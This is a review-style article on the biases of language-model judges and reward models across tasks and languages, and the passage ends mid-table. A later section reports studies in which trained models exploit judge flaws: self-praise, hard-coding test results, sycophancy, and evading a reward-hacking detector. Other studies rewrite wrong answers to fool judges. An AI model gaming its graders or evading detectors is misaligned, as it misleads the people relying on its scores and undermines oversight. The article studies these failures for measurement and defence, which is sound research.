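# How the Biases of Language-Model Judges Vary Across Tasks and Languages

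## What a language-model judge is and how its biases are measured

A language-model judge is a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, used to assess answers instead of writing them. The judge receives a question, one or more answers and instructions with the criteria, and returns a verdict, which may be a number, a yes or no, or a choice of the better answer. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) includes graders, critics, verifiers and reward models among the forms of this practice. A reward model is trained to score answers, and its scores are then used to train another model. Researchers turned to judges because human raters are slow and expensive, and because older automatic metrics count the words an answer shares with a reference text, which helps little when a question has many good answers.

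Judges also respond to things other than quality. They may favor an answer because it came first, is longer or includes a citation, and researchers call a systematic shift of this kind a bias. It is hard to establish whether the same biases appear in chat, mathematics, code, safety decisions and text in other languages, partly because researchers check the judge's verdict against a different standard in each.

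### Three ways of judging

In pairwise judging, the judge sees two answers and picks the better one, or declares a tie if the instructions allow it. For example, if a user asks for advice on business etiquette in Japan and two chatbots each write a list of tips, the judge reads both lists and returns the label of the better one, such as "A". In pointwise judging, the judge sees only one answer and scores it, for example giving the first list 7 out of 10.

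When a judge marks against a reference answer, its prompt includes a known solution. *U-MATH* (Chernyshev, Polshkov and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of university mathematics, includes a problem that gives the position of a particle as s(t) = 2t³ − 3t² − 12t + 8 and asks when the particle speeds up. The reference answer is between t = 0 and t = ½, and again after t = 2. Someone who writes "between −1 and ½, and after 2" has done the calculus correctly but forgotten that time cannot be negative here, so the judge should mark the solution wrong. The judge should also accept correct answers written in a different form from the reference, such as 0.5x or 9x/18 for x/2.

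*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes all three methods and their drawbacks. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models compared, while separate scores can miss small differences. Pairwise and pointwise verdicts can also disagree. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), two small OpenAI models judged 29 pairs of strong answers fifty times each. The judges often picked a winner even though their own average scores for the two answers differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points on a ten-point scale. The study is tiny, but it gives reason not to treat a pairwise win as a higher score.

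Many results and decisions now depend on these verdicts. The accuracy figures that U-MATH reports for other models come from a judge. Developers also use judges to supply rewards in training. According to *Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026), software agents rely on judges to rank candidate patches and to decide when to call in a human reviewer. In safety tests, a judge decides whether a chatbot complied with a harmful request, and *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) points out that such benchmarks assume the verdict is a reliable proxy for compliance. A judge's bias can therefore lead to wrong rankings, or to habits in models trained on its verdicts.

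### What counts as the truth in the five settings

In open-ended chat, judges are checked against human preferences. For MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, Zheng and colleagues collected about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students. When votes for a tie were excluded, two people agreed on first-turn answers 81% of the time, and GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, agreed with people 85% of the time. With ties included, two people agreed only 63% of the time, compared with 33% for random voting. Because people disagree with each other this often, a judge that disagrees with a particular voter is not necessarily wrong.

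Math problems usually have a known answer, but someone still has to check whether a solution matches it. To test the judges, Chernyshev and colleagues took 271 of their own problems and 1,084 solutions to them by four models. Software checked whether each final answer was formally equivalent to the reference answer. It found no match in roughly 40% of cases, and human experts decided those because the software sometimes failed to read a correct answer.

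For code, test results determine which answer counts as correct. For *CodeJudgeBench*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran candidate programs against unit tests (short checks that a given input produces the right output) and labelled a program good only if it passed every one. The judge then has to pick the good program from a pair without running either. Tests are a firmer standard than a vote, but Zhao and colleagues caution that practical test suites are often partial, so a faulty program can pass.

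Safety judgments are based on human labels or a written policy. A refusal to explain how to pick a lock may be right under one company's policy and needlessly cautious under another's. Even under a single policy, the correct verdict can be unclear. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* therefore treats disagreement over ambiguous cases and sensitivity to the policy's wording as separate problems.

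Text in languages other than English overlaps with the other settings, since an answer in Swahili may be chat, mathematics or code. Researchers can use translations of the same answer in two languages, or collect ratings from people who read the language. With translations, they don't need to know how good the answer is. They only need to assume that both versions deserve the same mark, which is reasonable if the translation is faithful.

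### Two meanings of bias

In one sense, a judge is biased if a change that should not matter alters its verdict. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) defines this formally. A judge returns the verdict y on a prompt P and the verdict ŷ on an altered prompt P̂, where the alteration leaves the relative merit of the answers unchanged. If y and ŷ differ, the judge is biased. This test does not require knowing which answer is better. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 compared two lists of tips on Japanese etiquette. It preferred list A, as the more detailed one, when A came first, but after a swap it preferred list B for the same reason.

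The other meaning of bias is a systematic difference between the judge's verdicts and those of people or tests. If human voters choose a model's answers in 40% of comparisons and the judge chooses them in 50%, the judge favours that model, whatever the cause.

A judge can be biased in either sense without being biased in the other. A judge that marks every solution correct is wrong about every faulty one, but length and citations never change its verdict. A judge can also become more accurate when an irrelevant cue sways it. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. These models marked answers down for an invented citation. The median model's accuracy rose from 66% to 81% when the citation was on the worse answer and fell to 41% when it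 was on the better one. Zhao and colleagues report the same pattern for language-model judges of code. Several cues in the prompt raised accuracy when they favoured the correct program and cut it substantially when they favoured the other. An experimenter who puts a cue only on wrong answers may therefore mistake bias for an improvement in the judge.

If human voters prefer longer answers regardless of substance, a judge that imitates them faithfully will agree with them but still break invariance, because length alone can change its verdicts. Someone also has to decide which features should not matter, and that decision is open to dispute. For example, Lukassen and colleagues concede that a judge may be right to mark down an invented citation, and that only a test with real citations could settle the question.

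Both kinds of bias differ from random inconsistency. Language models normally generate text with some randomness, so the same prompt can produce a different verdict on a second run. In Yagubyan's experiment, an average of 13.6% of the repeated verdicts went against the majority for their pair, and turning the randomness setting down to zero reduced the inconsistency but did not eliminate it. (Yagubyan shuffled the order of the answers between runs, so the figure probably includes some position bias too.) Taking a majority vote over repeated runs reduces random error, but it doesn't correct a bias that pushes every run the same way. A panel of several judges helps only to the extent that the judges err independently. The jury experiment in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) failed because its judges' errors were not independent.

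### The basic measures

A hypothetical example shows how the usual measures relate to each other. A judge compares 100 pairs of answers, each with one from model M and one from model N. M's answer is better in every pair. The judge sees each pair in both orders, giving 200 verdicts, and may not call a tie.

| Verdict with M first | Verdict with N first | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| M | M | 60 |
| N | N | 12 |
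| M (shown first) | N (shown first) | 22 |
| N (shown second) | M (shown second) | 6 |

The verdict flips in 28% of pairs, the sum of the last two rows. Position preference is measured separately, by how often the judge chooses the answer in first place. It did so once in each of the 72 stable pairs and in both orders in 22 other pairs, for a total of 116 out of 200 verdicts. That is 58%, eight points above an even split. A judge that tossed a coin would flip on about half of all pairs but show no preference for either position.

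Accuracy, the share of verdicts for the better answer, is 148 out of 200, or 74%. It would have been 82% if the experimenter had always shown M first, and 66% if M had always come second. It is easy to keep the order fixed by mistake. For example, the dataset of Ye and colleagues always puts the better answer first, so Lukassen and colleagues shuffled the order before using it.

Some of the 28 flips may be due to chance. To find out how many, Lukassen and colleagues send the unaltered prompt twice. The consistency rate is the share of verdicts that stay the same when the prompt is repeated, and the robustness rate is the share that stay the same when it is altered. They call the difference between the two rates the excess, and it measures the part that chance does not explain. If 10 of the 100 verdicts in the invented case change on repetition, the excess is 90 − 72 = 18 points. Correcting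 for chance can reverse a comparison. The median typed decision model looked steadier than the median language-model judge of 2026 in eight of eleven tests by the robustness rate, but in only three by the excess, because the decision models hardly ever change a verdict by chance.

Win-rate shift measures how much a surface cue changes how often an answer wins. A surface cue is a feature that can change a verdict without changing the answer's substance. In the invented case, N wins 52 of 200 verdicts, or 26%. When the experimenter adds a made-up citation to each of N's answers and repeats the test, N wins 70, or 35%. The win-rate shift is nine points, and accuracy drops from 74% to 65%. If the citations had been added to M's answers instead and had the same effect, accuracy would have risen to 83%. The size of the shift also depends on how closely the answers are matched, so a nine-point shift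 in one setting may not be equivalent to a nine-point shift in another.

Accuracy tends to improve along with the other measures but cannot replace them. Across eight judges on one dataset, *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* found a correlation of −0.96 between accuracy and the share of verdicts that flipped after a swap. Yet MiniMax-M2.7, one of the stronger judges, still changed 14.7% of its verdicts. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) reports each judge's accuracy on unaltered data in one table and its susceptibility to twelve biases in another, and finds that strong models remain highly susceptible to several.

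### Where the standard list of biases comes from

Most names for these biases come from the 2023 MT-Bench paper by Zheng and colleagues. Its 80 questions, ten each on writing, roleplay, extraction, reasoning, mathematics, coding, science and the humanities, were all meant to show which chatbot people would prefer. The paper describes three biases, including position bias and verbosity bias, now more often called length bias. To measure position bias, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each opening question twice and showed judges the two similar answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders in 65% of cases and Claude-v1 in 24%. To measure verbosity bias, they took 23 answers with numbered lists and added a rephrased copy of each list. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded version 91% of the time, and GPT-4 only 9%. Order has little effect on the newer language-model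 judges, from 2026, that Lukassen and colleagues tested, though it still changes some verdicts of all eight typed decision models.

The third term, self-enhancement bias, came from social psychology, and the evidence for the bias was weaker. Compared with human voters, GPT-4 gave its own answers a 10% higher win rate and Claude-v1 gave its own a 25% higher one, but both also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. Zheng and colleagues declined to conclude that the bias existed. The founding paper therefore already used "bias" in two senses, as a change in verdict caused by order or padding and, for self-preference, as a departure from human votes.

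Later work added more biases to the list. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) traces this work from MT-Bench through CoBBLEr, a benchmark that added claimed majorities and distracting remarks, to CALM, Ye and colleagues' framework of twelve biases, including authority, emotional tone and the social identity attached to an answer. Zhao and colleagues then adapted CALM's method to code. Covering more subjects did not always test a new kind of judging. CALM includes mathematics problems, for instance, but both answers in each pair are correct and differ in clarity, so the judge mostly chooses between styles of explanation. One of the twelve biases, fallacy oversight, is the tendency to overlook a faulty step in the reasoning and consider only whether the final result is right. None of the twelve concerns a readiness to accept a wrong final result, a preference for refusals, or the language of the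 answer. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 accepted wrong solutions to elementary problems it could solve itself, but they attributed this to limited ability in mathematics. They also wrote that their study "largely neglects safety".

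## What it means for a bias to be the same in two settings

The length biases found in chat and in code may have little in common besides the name. Someone who calls length bias stable across the two settings may mean that it exists in both, that it has the same direction, that it has a similar size, or that the judges rank in the same order by how biased they are. These claims need different evidence, and one can be true while another is false.

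### Existence, direction, size and ranking

A bias exists in a setting if an irrelevant change alters more verdicts than chance does, whichever direction the verdicts move. Suppose a judge changes 15% of its verdicts in both chat and mathematics when an experimenter adds a citation to one of two answers. In chat, almost all the changes favour the answer with the citation, but in mathematics almost all go against it. The robustness rate, the share of verdicts that stay the same, is 85% in both settings, so it does not show that the bias has reversed.

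Comparisons of size and ranking need several judges working on the same material. Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *BiasScope*, tested seven small open judges in this way. They had a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, rewrite the worse answer in each pair so that it displayed a feature a judge might favour but still reached a wrong result. When a judge chose the rewritten answer, the researchers asked it to expand on its reasoning, and the larger model identified the biases behind that explanation. Those biases then guided another round of rewriting. They included preferences for unusual information and for answers that match the source text exactly.

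The final test used JudgeBench, a collection of answer pairs labeled for objective correctness in mathematics, code, general knowledge and logical reasoning. The table shows how many percentage points each judge's error rate rose, averaged over the biases that Lai and colleagues kept for that judge.

| Judge | Mathematics | Code | Knowledge | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 15.8 | 11.4 | 7.1 | −0.4 |
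| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7 | 9.1 | 11.3 | 6.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.7 | 7.3 | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| InternLM3-8B | 10.7 | 3.6 | 3.5 | 5.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10.6 | −0.4 | 5.7 | 0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.9 | 10.7 | 8.1 | 13.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 2.5 | 5.9 | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Average | 11.1 | 6.8 | 6.1 | 5.5 |

For Llama-3.1-8B, the rewriting raises the error in all four subjects, so the bias has the same direction in each. Its size varies, and the rise in mathematics is more than twice the rise in reasoning.

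A bias can have a similar average size in two settings but rank the judges differently. In code and reasoning, the average rises are close, at 6.8 and 5.5 points, but the order of the judges in one subject barely predicts their order in the other (the rank correlation is 0.07, though seven judges are too few for a firm estimate). Mistral-7B is the least affected judge in reasoning and the most affected in code, so someone who used the reasoning results to pick a judge for code would have picked the worst of the seven. The ranking can also stay the same while the size changes, as it would if every judge's shift were twice as large in one setting as in another.

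### How a study can create a false difference

A cue can lower a judge's accuracy only by overturning verdicts that were correct without it, and starting accuracy varies a great deal between settings. *CodeScaler* (2026) reports that the reward model SkyworkRM-8B picked the better answer in 96.5% of safety pairs, 80.6% of chat pairs, 75.0% of mathematics pairs and 73.6% of code pairs. If a cue overturned one in twenty of the model's correct verdicts in every setting, accuracy would fall by 4.8 points in safety and by 3.7 in code.

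The quality gap between the two answers matters even more, as a simple model shows. Let g be the lead in quality that the judge sees, on average, in the better answer, and let b be the advantage that a cue gives to the worse one. The judge's perception also contains random error with a standard deviation of 1, and the judge picks whichever answer comes out ahead. It is then right with probability Φ(g) without the cue and Φ(g − b) with it, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Set b to 0.5 throughout:

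- When the answers are equally good in the judge's eyes (g = 0), the share of correct verdicts falls from 50% to 31%.
- When g = 1, it falls from 84% to 69%.
- When g = 2, it falls from 97.7% to 93.3%.

The bias is the same in all three cases, but the measured loss is 19, 15 and 4 points. A chat study that pairs two chatbots of similar quality may therefore find a larger effect than a code study that pairs a working program with an obviously broken one, even if the judge gives the cue the same weight in both.

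Researchers also alter answers in different ways. Lai and colleagues changed only the worse answer. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* describes a two-sided change for seven of its twelve biases. A model adds the feature to the worse answer and removes or weakens it in the better one. This makes the contrast between the answers starker, so comparing these results with those of a one-sided study does not isolate the effect of the setting.

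Changing the rewriting model can reverse which of two subjects shows the larger rise in error, even when the judge and the questions stay the same. With Qwen2.5-72B as the rewriter, Llama-3.1-8B's error rose by 15.7 points in mathematics and 9.1 in code. When Lai and colleagues used the smaller GPT-OSS-20B instead, the rise was 8.9 points in mathematics and 15.4 in code. With GPT-OSS-120B, the rise was again larger in mathematics. The list of biases also changed with the rewriter, from 29 to 9 to 19, so the differences in error may not come from wording alone.

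An alteration may also introduce a second cue, such as length, since rewritten answers tend to be longer. Lai and colleagues checked for this on another benchmark by cutting the rewritten answers back to their original length. Llama-3.1-8B's error rose from 24.9% to 46.4% after rewriting and fell to 27.9% after the cut. They conclude that length alone does not explain the effect, since a small rise remains. But the cut removed 18.5 of the 21.5 points. Some of that may be because it also removed the feature they had added, but length could well account for much of the rise. If a rewriter lengthens answers more in one subject than in another, a length bias will look like a difference in some other bias.

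The form of the verdict can also hide or reveal a bias. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) used judges that take one short factual answer and return the probability that it is correct. One judge gave "Rome" a probability of 0.96 as the capital of the Roman Republic. This answer is marked right at the usual threshold of 0.5 but wrong at a strict threshold of 0.98. A pairwise comparison would reveal the judge's doubt only if the rival answer scored above 0.96. Similarly, a reward model that scores each answer separately cannot have a position bias, so the absence of that bias is not evidence of better judgment.

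The most obvious reason a bias can falsely appear to differ between two settings is that different judges were tested in them. On the benchmark from *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, concrete detail such as extra numbers and technical terms overturned 1.4% of the correct verdicts of Kimi-K2 and 75.1% of those of Auto-J-13B, a model trained specially for judging. If one team had tested Kimi-K2 in chat and another had tested Auto-J-13B in code, the gap between their results would mostly reflect the difference between the judges, rather than between chat and code. A judge that is merely uncertain on hard questions can also appear biased, including toward its own answers.

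### Which subject was most vulnerable in BiasScope?

Lai and colleagues conclude that simple domains are more vulnerable to bias. Mathematics had the lowest error before the rewriting and the largest average rise in error after it. Whether mathematics is the most vulnerable domain depends on what one divides the rise by.

| | Mathematics | Code | Knowledge | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error before | 32.0% | 47.5% | 44.8% | 43.4% |
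| Rise in error, in points | 11.1 | 6.8 | 6.1 | 5.5 |
| Rise as a share of correct verdicts | 16% | 13% | 11% | 10% |
| Rise as a share of the lead over chance | 62% | 273% | 118% | 84% |

In mathematics, the judges' accuracy fell 11.1 points from 68.0%, a net loss of 16% of their correct verdicts. The loss is net because some wrong verdicts may also have become correct. A coin toss would be right half the time, so the judges began 18.0 points above chance and lost 62% of that lead. In code, they began only 2.5 points above chance, and a loss of 6.8 points left them below it. As a share of the lead over chance, the loss in mathematics was the smallest of the four subjects.

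The lead over chance is useful for deciding whether a judge is still usable after the alteration, but it is a poor measure of the bias itself when the lead is tiny. If the starting error in code had been just one point lower, the figure of 273% would have been 194%. Three of the seven judges were already wrong on more than half the code pairs, so they had no lead to lose. The model with g and b is more suitable here because it accounts for starting accuracy and still works near chance. Applied to the averages, it gives the cues an advantage of about 0.29 in mathematics and between 0.14 and 0.17 in the other three subjects. Mathematics therefore stands out even after adjusting for the judges' starting accuracy.

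This does not show that simplicity is the reason. The pattern was reversed among the other three subjects, where code was the hardest and had the largest rise, and reasoning was the easiest and had the smallest. The two judges with the lowest overall error at the start, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen3-8B, had their largest rises in reasoning. Mathematics was the subject in which Qwen3-8B made the fewest mistakes and was least affected by the rewriting.

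When a judge cannot tell which answer is right, it may rely on other features of the answers, and a surface cue should then have its greatest effect. Lai and colleagues suggest instead that a judge facing a task beyond its ability decides more or less at random, so that a bias makes little difference. The code results fit the first explanation better, because the average error rose to 54.3%, while random verdicts would have kept it at 50%.

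How Lai and colleagues selected biases also limits what the averages can show. They kept a bias for a judge only if it raised that judge's total error on JudgeBench, then reported the average rise on the same benchmark. Because they dropped any candidate that lowered the error, the overall rise was bound to be positive, and some of the biases they kept will have passed by luck. Since they selected on total error, a bias that caused many errors in mathematics and prevented a few in code could still pass. The number of biases kept also ranged from 14 for Qwen3-8B to 48 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, so each row of the first table averages over a different set.

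A simpler worry is that rewriting could accidentally turn a wrong answer into a right one, in which case the judge would be correct to choose it. This turned out to be a minor problem. When Lai and colleagues had another model compare the final answers in each pair, it marked them as matching in 8.5% of rewritten pairs and 6.6% of original pairs.

They also used ten of the biases found in the smallest judge to build a harder benchmark, JudgeBench-Pro. OpenAI's GPT-4o chose the wrong answer in 74.7% of its pairs, and ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.6 did so in 20.4%. Large models can evidently share weaknesses found in a small one. The percentages don't show how large those weaknesses are, though, because the benchmark contains only pairs that another model, Qwen3-32B, had judged wrongly with the answers in both orders.

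### Counting only verdicts that were correct before

*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* introduces JudgeBiasBench, a benchmark that accounts for starting accuracy by considering only the pairs that the judge got right before the alteration. Its bias sensitivity rate is the share of those verdicts that become wrong afterward. If a judge is right on 80 of 100 pairs and 12 of those 80 verdicts become wrong, the rate is 15%. If 5 of the 20 originally wrong verdicts also become right, accuracy falls by only 7 points, but the rate is still 15%.

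The idea behind this is that a mistake need not be a bias. A judge that prefers an answer giving 7 as the square root of 36 has failed at arithmetic, whatever the style of the answer. JudgeBiasBench accordingly drops fallacy oversight, which Ye and colleagues had counted as a bias. Its own twelve fall into four groups:

- Seven concern the style of an answer: length, cited authorities, attractive formatting, a confident tone, agreement with the user, emotional tone and concrete detail.
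- Two concern the surroundings: a claim that most people prefer one answer, and a remark such as "wait, let me think about it" between the two answers, which makes the later one look like a correction.
- One is position.
- Two concern identity: a statement of the writer's gender or race at the start of the better answer.

The pairs come from a large collection of human preferences, and a strong model checked most of the altered pairs to make sure the better answer was still better. Of the 18 judges, all from 2025 or earlier, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest overall rate, at 10.2%, and Prometheus-7B, a model trained for judging, had the highest, at 42.4%. General-purpose models did better than most of the specially trained judges that write out a verdict. Length, position and formatting remained a problem for all types of judge. Reward models were more sensitive to identity than judges that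 write out their verdicts. A statement of race overturned, on average, 32% of the reward models' correct verdicts, compared with 24% for the judges that write theirs out.

Accuracy on the unaltered pairs did not reliably predict bias sensitivity. Two reward models built on Llama-3.1-8B were both right about 83% of the time, yet one had a bias sensitivity rate of 11.4% and the other 23.3%. The overall rates for reward models cover only nine of the twelve biases, because the other three require a prompt that contains both answers. The 11.4% is therefore not directly comparable with Claude's 10.2%.

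The bias sensitivity rate rises when a judge guesses more often, so a judge that guesses more in code than in chat will seem more biased in code. A judge that tosses a coin has no bias, but about half of its correct verdicts turn wrong on the second toss, giving a rate of about 50%. A judge that reliably judges 80 of 100 pairs correctly and guesses on the other 20 gets about 90 right. About 5 of those turn wrong the second time, giving a rate below 6%.

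The problem becomes clear when changes from wrong to right are counted too. Guessing produces equal numbers in each direction, whereas a cue attached to the worse answer should produce many more changes from right to wrong. GPT-3.5 made 1,087 changes from right to wrong and 118 from wrong to right, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet made 384 and 291. GPT-3.5's bias sensitivity rate is about three and a half times Claude's, but its net loss of accuracy is ten times as large, 21.5 points against 2.1. For one of the Skywork reward models, the counts were 288 and 243, a gap small enough to be chance. A fair comparison of two settings would report both counts and the starting accuracy, and correct for chance as Lukassen and colleagues do.

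Training can make a judge less sensitive to cues, though the benefit may not reach every setting. When Lai and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on preference pairs containing the biases they had found, its error on a separate benchmark fell from 10.9% to 5.1% on reasoning questions but rose from 13.6% to 20.2% on safety questions. Training on the unaltered pairs raised the safety error even more, to 22.9%, so the added biases did not cause the increase, but they did not prevent it.

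### Why stability matters for training

A model trained on a judge's verdicts can pick up the judge's biases. In a typical setup, the model writes several answers to each question, the judge scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The argument that the stability of these biases matters for training depends on a few premises, some better supported than others.

A model can learn to exploit a judge's bias during training only if it sometimes produces the feature the judge favours. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) could predict which flaw in a judge a model would exploit first from how often the model produced each pattern and how often the judge accepted it.

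What the model learns must also carry over to new questions. Yue and Vance tested this in 814 training runs on short factual questions. When a judge rewarded a wrong answer, only 9% of the effect carried over to new questions. But when a grader rewarded long answers, the model wrote long answers to new questions in all eight runs. This difference makes sense because a model can lengthen its answer to any question, while a particular wrong fact is useful for only one.

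Given those two premises, the direction of the bias in each setting determines which habit raises the score. Suppose that 50% of the training questions are chat, 30% mathematics and 20% code, and that a habit such as adding a summary changes the average score by 0.10 in any setting where the judge is biased for or against it. If the judge favors summaries in all three settings, a model that always adds one gains 0.10 without having to distinguish between kinds of question.

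Now suppose the judge scores responses with summaries higher in chat but lower in mathematics and code. A model that always adds a summary gains 0.05 in chat but loses 0.03 in mathematics and 0.02 in code, so its net gain is zero. A model that adds summaries only in chat gains 0.05. The judge's bias is as strong as before in every setting, but only a model that can distinguish the settings gains from it.

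The mix of tasks also matters. With 70% chat, 20% mathematics and 10% code, adding summaries everywhere gains 0.07 and loses 0.03, for a net gain of 0.04. Training could then push summaries into mathematics even though the judge penalises them there. A strong preference in one setting can similarly outweigh small penalties in the others. Whether several judges rank in the same order of bias in each setting matters to a developer choosing between them, but it doesn't affect a model trained on only one.

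Opposite biases may not cancel out in a varied training set, because Yue and Vance's main result suggests that models can easily tell settings apart. Their models received 1 point for an answer the judge accepted, 0 for one it rejected and half a point for "I don't know". The 750 training questions included some about capitals of former states. Llama-3.1-8B answered twelve of these correctly, and a strict judge rejected eleven of the twelve answers. After training, the model answered "I don't know" to unseen questions about 98% of the former capitals it had been able to name, but it still answered questions about present-day countries.

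Yue and Vance then copied another judge's verdicts and set the marks for those twelve answers by hand. Llama refused 31% of the former capitals when none of the twelve answers were rejected, 85% when four were, and 97% when all were. A model that can distinguish Yugoslavia from Kazakhstan on so little evidence should easily distinguish a proof from a request for travel tips. If so, opposite biases would produce different habits in different settings rather than cancel out. Still, these models had 7 to 8 billion parameters and answered in a few words, and Yue and Vance's one attempt at a refusal task did not settle whether the effect extends to it.

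The same bias in a judge can affect the model being trained differently in different settings. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added the same artificial bonus to a judge's scores for instruction following and health advice whenever an answer had a chosen feature. In both settings, the model learned to use favoured words and praise its own answers, but it learned to add blessings only in health advice and to adopt a favoured format only in instruction following. Wang and colleagues suspect that the missing habits were too rare in the other setting for the model to discover them during training.

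They also tested the models outside their training setting. The model that learned to praise itself while training on instructions scored 23.7 on an instruction-following benchmark, compared with 33.3 for a model trained without the bonus. On Arena-Hard, a chat benchmark that uses a language-model judge, it scored higher than that model, 10.5 to 8.5. Wang and colleagues think self-praise may have raised its score with this judge too. After training on health advice, however, the self-praising model scored lower on Arena-Hard than its counterpart, 8.5 to 10.6. These overall scores do not show how often the models praised themselves in chat.

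In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained models to get high scores from a reward model by exploiting its flaws while evading a detector, then measured the unwanted behaviour directly. In code, a model can cheat by hard-coding the expected test results. Training on code alone raised the rate of sycophancy (giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees) from 36.2% to 58.7%. Training on sycophancy raised the rate of cheating in code from 4.2% to 28.3%.

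Hard-coded test results and agreement with a mistaken user have no surface feature in common, so something broader than a single habit seems to have carried over. But the training rewarded evasion as well as high scores, and ordinary training does not reward evasion. The starting figures also come from a model before reinforcement learning, so some of the rise could be a general effect of reinforcement learning. Neither Beigi and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues mixed a setting where a judge rewards a habit with one where it penalises the same habit, so the evidence for that case is still the arithmetic above and the twelve capitals.

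## Preference for an answer because of its position

Position bias is a preference for the answer shown first or second, whatever its quality. If a judge sees a pair of answers in both orders and picks the one shown first both times, that counts as a preference for the first position, and likewise for the second. A judge that often changes its choice of answer when the order changes may still have no overall preference for either position.

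In *Judging the Judges*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024) measured how often judges' verdicts changed when the answers were swapped, and which position the judges favored, on MT-Bench and on DevBench, a set of software-design tasks. On DevBench, GPT-3.5 was inconsistent on 24% of pairs, favoring the first answer in about 13% of pairs and the second in 11%. Chance explains little of this, since its verdicts were 99% stable when the researchers repeated identical prompts. Order did affect GPT-3.5, but the favored position varied from pair to pair. Claude 3 Haiku was inconsistent on 77% of the same pairs and favored the second answer in nearly all of those cases.

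Shi and colleagues score the lean from −1 to 1. Their formula simplifies to the share of pairs that lean second minus the share that lean first, here called the net lean. When one answer is right and the judge may not declare a tie, the net lean is the same size as the accuracy gap between the two orders. In the earlier invented example, both are 16 points (22 − 6 for the pairs and 82 − 66 for accuracy). This lets readers compare chat studies, which count flips, with code studies, which report accuracy.

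### Why close answers are more vulnerable

In the model with g and b, the same bias changes fewer verdicts when one answer is clearly better. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar model to position. Let θ be how much better the judge considers answer A than answer B, and let β be the advantage the judge gives to the first answer, negative if it favors the second. The log odds that the judge picks A over B are 2θ + 2β when A comes first and 2θ − 2β when B comes first.

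Suppose that β is 0.5 and the judge cannot declare a tie. If the answers are equally good (θ = 0), the judge picks A 73% of the time when A is first and 27% when it is second, a gap of 46 percentage points. The gap shrinks to 22 points when θ = 1 and to 4 when θ = 2.

Position bias depends on the gap in quality that the judge perceives, so the predictions differ across the five settings. Chat should show a large effect because two good chatbots often write answers of similar merit. In mathematics and code, a judge that notices a wrong result sees a large gap between the answers. If the judge misses the mistake, the answers look alike and their order can decide the verdict. Studies of safety judging report position shifts of 4% to 30%. A refusal should be easy to tell from a harmful answer, but two cautious replies may be hard to tell apart. A judge that reads Swahili poorly should be less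 consistent in Swahili than in English.

The oldest evidence fits these predictions. Zheng and colleagues broke down position bias on MT-Bench by type of question in 2023:

| Category | Same verdict in both orders | Leans first | Leans second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanities | 36% | 60% | 4% |
| Writing | 42% | 46% | 12% |
| Science | 44% | 54% | 2% |
| Roleplay | 68% | 30% | 2% |
| Reasoning | 76% | 20% | 4% |
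| Extraction | 78% | 12% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 86% | 4% | 10% |
| Coding | 86% | 14% | 0% |

They do not name the judge for this breakdown. Every figure is a multiple of 2%, which suggests only about 50 comparisons per category, so the apparent lean toward the second answer in mathematics may come from three pairs. Consistency on mathematics and coding also does not imply accuracy, since Zheng and colleagues note that judges were confident on these questions even when they were wrong.

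In another test, they varied the gap in quality by changing which models' answers GPT-4 compared. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders on 67.5% of pairs from GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1, which performed similarly. That share rose to 73.8% when GPT-3.5 was paired with Vicuna-13B, a weaker open model, and to 98.8% when it was paired with the much weaker LLaMA-13B.

Shi and colleagues also found that consistency rises with the quality gap, but part of that result follows from how they defined the gap. They estimated it from the judge's own win rates and counted every flipped pair as half a win for each side. If all of a model's pairs flipped, its win rate would be exactly 50% and its estimated quality gap zero, however good its answers were. The GPT-4 comparison avoids this problem, though it covers only three pairs of models. The lengths of the answers and the prompt were barely related to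 position bias in Shi and colleagues' data.

### Position bias in code

CodeJudgeBench, which labels programs by running them against unit tests, shows what happens when the mistakes are hard to see. Jiang and colleagues built its 5,352 pairs from programming-competition problems and tested 26 judges on three tasks:

- In code generation, the judge chooses between two programs.
- In code repair, it also sees a faulty program with its error message, and chooses between two attempted fixes.
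- In test writing, it chooses between two test cases, one of which gives the wrong expected output.

General-purpose judges had to write their own solution before comparing the answers, and could not declare a tie. Every judge saw each pair of answers in both orders. The table shows accuracy, averaged over the two orders, and the position preference that Jiang and colleagues describe.

| Judge | Generation | Repair | Tests | Lean |
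|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.0% | 84.9% | 79.5% | Smallest of the judges |
| Qwen3-32B | 74.9% | 75.1% | 67.3% | First in generation, second in repair |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.3% | 70.9% | 65.7% | Second in all three tasks |
| RM-R1 32B | 65.8% | 63.9% | 58.2% | Second in all three tasks |

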